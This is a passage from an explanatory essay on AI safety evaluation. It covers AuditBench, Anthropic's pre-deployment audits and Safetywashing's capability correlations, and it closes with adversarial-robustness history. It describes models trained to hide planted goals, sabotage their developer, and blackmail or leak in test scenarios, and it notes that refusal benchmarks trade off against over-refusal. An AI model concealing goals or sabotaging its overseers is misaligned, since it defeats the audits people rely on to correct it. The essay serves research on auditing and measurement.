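Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, called Marks's post reasonable, but his largest concern was that the testbeds would differ too much from the most worrying kinds of misalignment for hill-climbing on them to be very useful. Current models are bad at concealing a secret aim consistently, so an auditor can often catch them by trying enough different conversations. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, testbeds built from current models will favor tools that stop working when they are most needed. He also pointed out that AI auditors have weaknesses that people don't, so a tool might raise an AI auditor's win rate by saving it effort that a human auditor would have made.

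Fabien Roger, also an alignment researcher, questioned the score. He expects a given auditing method to succeed nearly always or almost never against a given model organism, so he thinks it matters much less whether a tool raises an auditor's success rate from 50% to 60% than whether it obviously helps a lot. In capabilities research, he says, people often make progress by combining small gains, as AlexNet's designers did, and a gain on one benchmark usually shows up on others. He expects the results of auditing methods to vary far more between model organisms, and suspects that success will look like a set of tricks that each cover part of the problem. He therefore sees most of the value in building good model organisms, especially ones that defeat every existing method.

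Marks agreed that this was the hard and important part, but took intermediate scores more seriously than Roger did. He also thought the proposal needed AI auditors. If researchers could play each game only once, the win rate couldn't measure progress.

### From one testbed to 56 models

Marks had also asked for open-source auditing software, so that researchers could compare tools on equal terms. Two months later, Anthropic released *Petri* (2025), the free program that Chen and colleagues later used for their behavioral audits. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, and it brought out behaviors including deception and attempts to undermine oversight. But nobody had planted these behaviors, so the exercise couldn't show what Petri had missed.

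In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, released AuditBench, a much larger set of auditing games. They planted 14 behaviors in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The behaviors included flattery, a secret loyalty to a country, and hostility to AI regulation. For each behavior, they trained some copies on chat transcripts that demonstrated it and others on thousands of invented documents that described it. When asked, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%.

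The team then trained the models to hide these behaviors, again in two ways. The milder method only showed a model examples of discreet answers, while the stricter one also penalized confessions. After the stricter training, confession rates fell to about 2% and 1%. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, AuditBench has 56 models.

The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and in most setups it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it submits ten guesses, and an AI judge awards a win if any of them describes the planted behavior. This scoring is generous because the agent isn't penalized for false alarms among the other nine guesses, which would matter to someone acting on the results of a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model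 in each of 13 setups, or 896 audits per setup.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Win rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

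Instead of having the target answer as a chatbot, the three best tools have it continue a piece of text, write the user's side of a conversation, or continue a reply that the auditor has started. A helper model supplies many different prompts for these techniques. Without the helper, the same three techniques won between 34.5% and 35.0% of the time, no better than chat alone. Interpretability tools helped on some models, but none did as well as the best three overall.

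Results for individual behaviors partly support Roger. When the team used documents to plant hostility to AI regulation and the milder training to hide it, the agent found it in one of 16 audits by chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the text-completion tool. But some scores fall in the middle. A sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks activations into recognizable features, reached 8 of 16. Averages can also hide large differences between behaviors. Petri's summaries lowered the overall win rate by 4.6 points, but they raised the number of audits that caught excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 to 41, while lowering the number that caught a planted attitude to animal welfare from 60 to 37. Someone choosing tools by average score would drop Petri, even though it finds things that chat tends to miss. The comparison also put Petri at a disadvantage, since its default instructions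 concentrate on opportunities for sabotage.

The team used a subset of 12 models to develop its tools. This is better than using one environment for everything, but the overall averages include those 12 models, and the regulation example comes from one of them. To save time during development, the team also judged tools by whether their output contained useful clues, without running full audits. Tools that did well on this quicker test often failed to help the agent. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available. Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. AuditBench scores therefore depend partly on how Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to behave, much as Greenblatt had warned.

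### Do gains carry over to other models?

The average win rate across all tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on transcripts with the stricter training. Text completion with a helper won more than 80% of audits on the document-trained models. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

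All four groups have the same 14 behaviors, so these differences come from how the team planted and hid them. A researcher with only the document-trained models would have thought the problem nearly solved. On ImageNet, the ranking of methods barely changed on new test images, but on AuditBench, a tool can be the best on one group of models and no help on another.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes an early attempt to climb AuditBench by rebuilding the tool for steering models toward honesty, which had done so badly. On document-trained models, the original version found the planted behavior in 35% to 39% of audits, compared with 42% to 44% for an auditor with no steering. The new version found it in 83% to 91%, closing at least two thirds of the gap to a perfect score. This is the sort of progress Marks hoped for, and it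 shows that a low first score may reflect a poor implementation of a good idea. But the team tested the tool only on document-trained models, where text completion had already done about as well, so the result doesn't show whether it would help on the harder ones.

Even when the flaw stays the same, then, the way a model organism is trained can decide which tools look good. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this more systematically with small models and harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They then tried four interpretability tools. How easily a tool found a quirk still depended heavily on the training method, and the methods that made one quirk easy to find often didn't make another easy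 to find.

They also trained student models on the outputs of the original ones, which passed on the quirk. One of the tools, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. An AI investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the students. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current model organisms are a doubtful basis for judging interpretability tools, and recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways. Their own models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

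Planted flaws can be either too easy or too hard to find, so we can't correct for this by assuming the bias always goes one way. Narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which makes a flaw easier to find. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training that installs a flaw can also damage a model's general abilities, and that a damaged model can be harder to interpret. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations into likely words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A low score may therefore mean that the tool is weak or that the model organism is broken.

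### Flaws that nobody planted

Few tests so far involve accidental flaws. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, followed a plan close to the one Marks had suggested and used flaws that other researchers had discovered. Their method briefly trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, but changes only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the tendency learns the behavior easily under this restriction, while other models don't.

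An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, while the other two behaviors stayed at 0%. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, so other researchers are already using that testbed. But the auditor has to name a behavior before looking for it, and Marks says thinking of the right hypothesis is most of the work. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit.

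Anthropic has also tested its procedure for auditing models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor examined models without knowing which ones the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The audit identified all three saboteurs and raised no alarm about two harmless models. Unlike AuditBench, this test could have revealed false alarms. But the team hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so this was an easy case by Greenblatt's standards.

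Later in 2026 Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, including Claude Mythos 5. It reported that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This single failure doesn't refute any particular tool, and Anthropic's full audit differs from the agent in AuditBench. But it confirms that an auditing process can succeed on planted saboteurs and miss a serious accidental flaw. The audit may have missed the flaw because audits don't look enough like real use. Anthropic had introduced a measure of this in March 2026, a "realism win rate" based on how hard it is to tell Petri's conversations from real ones.

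The incidents also give researchers a released model with a known accidental flaw, the kind of model Marks had wanted for testing auditors. Researchers could give the tools that did best on AuditBench to auditors who know nothing about the incidents, and see whether those auditors find what Anthropic missed.

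## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability?

In an auditing game, researchers compare tools on the same set of models, so they can't mistake a smarter model for a better tool. Developers more often use safety benchmarks to compare models. A new model usually knows more and reasons better than the one it replaces, and this alone may raise its score on a safety benchmark. Someone could therefore hill-climb on such a benchmark just by doing ordinary AI development.

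In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this happens. Their title means presenting better capabilities as better safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Richard Ren later led the MASK paper. They compared 26 chat models and 27 base models, which predict text but haven't been trained for conversation.

The study covers models much weaker than today's. Its two most capable chat models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. The team left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and when they scored GPT-4o separately, it was well ahead of all the others.

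### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The team first gave every model 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school math problems). They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

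They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. There are good reasons to read it as a measure of ability, although the procedure doesn't guarantee that it is one. Models with a high score did well on all 12 tests, and among base models the score correlated almost perfectly with the amount of computing used in training.

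Finally, the team oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If there are m models without ties, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank on ability and its rank on safety, then

capabilities correlation = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the safety ranking exactly reversed the ability ranking, the correlation would be −1. Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%, but they aren't proportions.

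For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They counted correlations below 40% as low. They also correlated safety scores directly with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
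|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the truth over common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI, Utility score | Behaves less harmfully in text-based games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
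| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. The ranking of chat models by TruthfulQA matched their ranking by capabilities score about as closely as students' SAT rankings match their ACT rankings. If a developer trained a larger model and advertised its higher TruthfulQA score as a gain in honesty, much of the gain would probably come from the model knowing more.

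The correlation between GPQA accuracy and general ability is less damaging than it looks. GPQA is on the list because researchers use its questions in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Answering the questions takes ability, but what matters in an oversight experiment is how much a supervision method improves the answers. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable. They may be right, but this correlation can't establish it.

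ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern moral behavior, yet their correlations with general ability have opposite signs. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and MACHIAVELLI tests what it does when a game rewards bad conduct. The team suggests that tests of moral knowledge may generally measure ability more than tests of conduct do, but warns against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations.

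The same questions can give very different results depending on how the answers are scored. The 81.2% for TruthfulQA comes from the multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge graded only whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. A weak model can avoid falsehoods by saying "I have no comment", but it needs some knowledge to give an answer that is both true and informative.

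### What a negative correlation means

A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. On the sycophancy test, for example, they were more likely to repeat whatever answer the user seemed to want. Ren and colleagues consider problems like this a good use of safety researchers' time, since developers won't solve them by making models bigger.

A benchmark with a strong negative correlation with general ability is still closely related to ability. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the team inverted its accuracy so that knowing less counts as safer. The inverted biosecurity score has a −87.5% correlation with ability, which is at least as strong as TruthfulQA's. The inversion makes sense because knowledge of this kind is the hazard. But a hill-climber could also raise the score by making the model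 worse at everything, so anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge also has to check that the model can still do ordinary work.

Incompetence can look like safety in tests of behavior too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined AgentHarm, which asks AI agents to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Its main score measures how much of the task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails is scored as safer. Among the 18 models compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. The main AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

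### A worked example: calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, should be right about 70% of the time. This matters for safety because people need to know when they can rely on an answer. Ren and colleagues compared two standard measures of calibration, and lower is better on both.

To calculate the Brier score, take the probability that the model gave to each possible answer, subtract 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, square the result, and average. RMS calibration error groups the answers by confidence instead. In each group it compares the stated confidence c with the share of answers that were right, a(c), and takes the square root of the average squared difference:

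RMS calibration error = √E[(a(c) − c)²]

If we look only at the model's confidence in the answer it chose, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

The first part of the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, measures how well the model's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. It is zero if the answers at each confidence level are all right or all wrong. It also shrinks when a model gets nearly everything right, so the Brier score partly reflects accuracy.

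Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Its calibration error is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time and always says it is certain. Its RMS calibration error is 0.10, which contributes 0.01 to the Brier score, and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. Model B therefore has the better (lower) Brier score, although it is overconfident and model A is perfectly calibrated.

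The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, chat models' accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with their calibration as measured by the Brier score, but only 20.1% as measured by RMS calibration error. For image classifiers on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. (These are correlations with accuracy on the same test, not with the capabilities score.) The contrast was smaller on some other datasets. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, RMS calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy, which is above the team's threshold for a low correlation but still far below the Brier score's 99.2%.

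The metric less correlated with general ability isn't better for every purpose. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Someone optimizing only RMS calibration error could reach zero by training a model to always report its average accuracy. The refinement term would expose this, so a metric without it isolates calibration better but is easier to game.

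### Three objections

A low correlation with general ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. On MACHIAVELLI, scores hardly differed between models, so a ranking could depend on small differences. Benchmarks that are independent of ability may also measure different kinds of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a check, using the original study's data, of nine benchmarks that had looked resistant to safetywashing. Most had very low correlations with one another, except for three jailbreak tests that agreed closely.

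The second objection is that a high correlation across models needn't matter to someone comparing methods on one fixed model, as Chen and colleagues' agents do. For example, if a method only changes how the model words its confidence, turning every "certain" into "90% sure", the refinement term of the Brier score stays the same and any improvement comes from calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for this, but reply that people don't stick to such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. Early researchers on image corruption, for instance, used metrics that corrected for a model's general performance, but later researchers drifted away from them.

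Their reply is a good reason to distrust a score in a product announcement, but a much weaker reason to distrust a controlled experiment. A researcher who starts every method from the same model removes most of the differences in ability that produced these correlations. Training can still make a model more or less capable, so the researcher should measure general ability before and after, which is easy to do. Hill-climbing on TruthfulQA from a fixed starting model could be useful even though TruthfulQA is a poor way to compare the honesty of two different models.

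Greater ability may also remove some hazards. A more knowledgeable medical chatbot, for example, is less likely to endanger a patient by confusing two drugs. Ren and colleagues agree that capable systems cause fewer accidents of this kind. But they argue that AI companies will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that will remain as models improve. They add that total risk can rise even while many safety scores improve, because the same models become more useful for building weapons.

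This advice is sensible, but it assumes that a correlation across existing models will hold for later ones, and it could change. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, may once have measured something distinct from ability, but its correlation with capabilities was 81.5% among the 2024 chat models. Training can also weaken a correlation. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. The 26 chat models also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only eight model families and eight of them were versions of Qwen 1.5.

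### Separating honesty from knowledge

A benchmark designer can keep ability out of a score by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs, as MASK does. A model that wrongly believes the US poverty rate was 15%, and says so to everyone, is honest by this standard. If its developers taught it the correct figure, its belief and its statements would change together and its honesty score would stay the same. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, learning the right answer to a question raises a model's score. MASK found that larger models knew more of the answers but were no more honest.

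Ability can still affect MASK scores. MASK doesn't count a model as lying when its answers to neutral questions are inconsistent, so a weak model that gives a different figure every time gets credit for honesty. As models improve and answer more consistently, more of their responses can count as lies, so their honesty scores could fall even if they were no more inclined to lie. Dividing the number of lies by the number of items on which the model had a consistent belief would make comparisons between models fairer.

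### What newer models show

Nobody seems to have repeated the *Safetywashing* analysis exactly on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. It grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, instead of calculating a single ability score. It then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

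Ability tests mostly agreed with each other, even across groups, while safety tests often disagreed within a group. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with ability tests than with others of their own kind, although for privacy and unsafe behavior those correlations were negative. The findings held when Desai and colleagues analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the problem Ren and colleagues described hasn't disappeared with newer models. But Desai's team didn't remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, which they suggest as a next step.

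Their clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had already criticized developers for reporting accuracy on the BBQ questions where the text does settle the answer, which the benchmark's designers had included only as a contrast. Two years later, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies published with a new commercial model.

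There is less evidence for AI agents. Wang and colleagues, a group of independent researchers, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU across 20 models. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 across the first nine models tested. A capabilities correlation based on a few models can therefore be badly wrong, and it applies to the particular score and models used, not to the benchmark as a whole.

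R-Judge's official score, F1, has a simpler problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If π is the share of records that really are unsafe, a program that calls everything unsafe gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this comes to 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Someone hill-climbing on F1 could outscore all five without teaching a model to recognize danger.

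Scores on tests of what agents choose to do seem less tied to ability than scores on tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones behaved less safely (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was much weaker among 40 models (−0.16), though the difference could be due to chance. They also found that some models from different companies had similar ability scores but quite different safety scores. Developers' choices may explain some of this, but it isn't possible to tell from the study which choices matter.

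A safety benchmark that doesn't track general ability can still measure something other than safety. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Refusal benchmarks may therefore largely measure general caution. A developer can raise a model's score on them without making it more capable or better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

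## What did years of raising one robustness score achieve?

Researchers have tried to raise one safety-related score, robust accuracy, for longer than they have worked on any of the benchmarks described so far. In 2013 a group found that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call these images adversarial examples, and by about 2020 they had written more than 3,000 papers on them. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of progress, is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter how an attacker alters them within a fixed limit.

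### What robust accuracy measures

The best-known version of the test uses CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test images fall into ten categories such as frogs, horses and trucks. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. If f is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ the list of changes, then

robust accuracy = share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

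The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights.

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, and an exact calculation is impractical for any useful network. Researchers instead attack each image and count the ones on which the attack fails. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that this gives only an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might have succeeded. A team that attacks its own defense badly therefore gets a higher score. Speech recognition researchers didn't have this problem, because putting less effort into testing couldn't lower a system's word error rate.

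The most common attack, projected gradient descent, is itself a form of hill-climbing. The attacker repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L))

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ∇L describes how the loss responds to each pixel value. The attacker moves every value a small distance α in the direction that makes the answer worse, then clips any change that exceeds the limit.

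### Why the early scores were worthless

A defender can stop this attack without making the classifier any more robust. If the loss is flat around an image, the attacker can't tell which small changes would increase it, even though a harmful change may be close by. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference that year and reported that seven relied on this effect. Attacks designed to get around the effect defeated those seven.

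Researchers then began to test their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defense. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

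In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked 49 models from recent papers and got lower robustness scores than the papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The table shows the five highest published scores among the models tested in the usual CIFAR-10 setting, along with the original adversarial training method from 2018.

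| Defense | Published robust accuracy | Croce and Hein's result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Original adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |

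Four of the five apparent leaders were less robust than the 2018 method they were supposed to improve on. The ranking by published scores was wrong, whereas the ImageNet ranking held up on new images. Someone hill-climbing on those scores would have copied adversarial interpolation and made their classifier worse.

### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

Croce and Hein wanted a test that a team couldn't weaken by accident. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, so nobody has to choose a step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth makes random changes and keeps the useful ones, so it can work even where the loss is flat.

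One of the gradient attacks also uses a new loss. A classifier gives each category a score z and picks the highest. If it is extremely confident, the usual loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replaced it with

loss = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_first − z_third)

where z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes the classifier look more confident without changing any of its decisions, and in this formula the constant cancels out. The effect can be large. On one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient attack with the usual loss left an apparent robust accuracy of 79.67%, while the four attacks together brought it down to 40.22%.

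Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack, which they rerun on every submitted model. They exclude types of classifier that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust, such as those that make random choices while labeling an image. They admit that this may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes improve robustness, but they preferred a reliable score to accepting every kind of model.

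A fixed test encourages people to tailor defenses to it, so the organizers also publish the lowest score anyone has obtained with an adaptive attack. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an extra operation to a finished classifier, raised the AutoAttack score of the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the new operation lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's score. The same happened with a second CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard that has this modification. A researcher who relied on AutoAttack alone would have kept a change that improved neither model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes the 75.28% model as the most robust.

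### How the best score rose from 44% to 74%

Because the scores are comparable, we can trace how they changed over time. They come from a copy of the leaderboard made in April 2026 and account for the adaptive attacks.

| Published | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabeled images |
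| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Larger network, with extra images |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Altered copies of training images |
| Mid-2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic images |
| Late 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | Redesigned network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images, larger network |

Every record holder used some form of adversarial training. At each step, the developer first attacks the training images, then adjusts the network to label the attacked versions correctly:

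minimize over θ: the average over images of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. With the usual ten-step attack, a round of training costs about nine times as much as normal.

Most of the later gains came from more and better training images. In 2020, one team trained the same type of large network with and without extra images, and it reached 65.87% robust accuracy with them and 57.14% without. In 2021, a mid-sized network reached 63.38% with 100 million synthetic images. In 2023, a network of the same size reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better generator.

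The 2024 record came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect synthetic data it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the size of the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The formula indicated that earlier teams had used networks that were too big for their datasets. Bartoldson's team tested this by training a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder on more images. With the same amount of computing, it scored 71.59%, about a point higher than the model it was meant to beat.

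The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing anyone uses. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The record model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

Scores have stopped rising, at least on this leaderboard. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 models in the CIFAR-10 setting, none published after 2024. Cost may be one reason, but many researchers had also moved on to language models, so the pause doesn't prove that better methods are impossible.

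Bunzel also calculated how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, which papers on new defenses rarely report. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models label 93.65% of unaltered images correctly on average, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so they make about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the difference comes from the design of the networks, but when Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap across the whole leaderboard was still 7.6 points. This loss is hard to see in the table above because both kinds of accuracy rise together there.

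### People get some of the images wrong too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit near 90% came from the test itself. The 8/255 rule is based on the assumption that such small changes never alter what an image shows. To check this, three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the record model had misclassified. The people got about 64% of them right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people labeled the other 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

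The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the correct category was no longer recognizable. Some were blurry, and 39% were what the team calls deceptive, meaning the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice. For example, an attacked image of a horse might look like another animal to most people. A classifier that still answered "horse" would score better on the benchmark but disagree with human eyesight, the standard the benchmark was supposed to represent.

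The true ceiling is therefore nearer 90% than 100%, which also affects when the score should count as saturated. Since 2018 the record has risen by 29.67 points, closing 53% of the gap to a perfect score and 64% of the gap to the human score. The remaining gap to the human score is real, because people still led by about 17 points after the team removed the invalid images, which raised the model's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%.

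These estimates are rough. The sample was only three colleagues, who knew what the study was about. The attacks targeted the network, and attacks designed to fool people might have lowered the human score further. Because AutoAttack makes new images for each model, the ceiling may also differ for the next one. Other researchers have found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks do, so the proportion of invalid images could grow as classifiers improve. Nobody noticed the problem while scores were low, because a classifier scoring 44% fails on many images that people find easy.

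### Would a higher score stop a real attacker?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already questioned the test for a different reason in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that most papers on defenses studied abstract "toy games" that matched no specific security problem. In these games, the attacker receives an image and may make only tiny changes to it. They asked which real attackers would face this restriction.

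One example from Gilmer and colleagues is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Viewers don't care if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen, so the streamer can make large, obvious changes, and real streamers do. Other attackers can choose their own starting image, or submit anything at all. Gilmer and colleagues wanted anyone who claimed a security benefit to describe at least one realistic attacker who would be limited to small changes, though they didn't claim that small changes never matter.

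Later work gives reasons to take this seriously. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier findings that simple rotations and shifts could fool leading classifiers, and that changing an image's hue and color intensity could push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. An image with altered colors may be far outside the 8/255 limit and still obviously show a frog. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard under other mathematical limits on how much an image can change, and claims to have found worst-case failures that tests using the standard limit miss.

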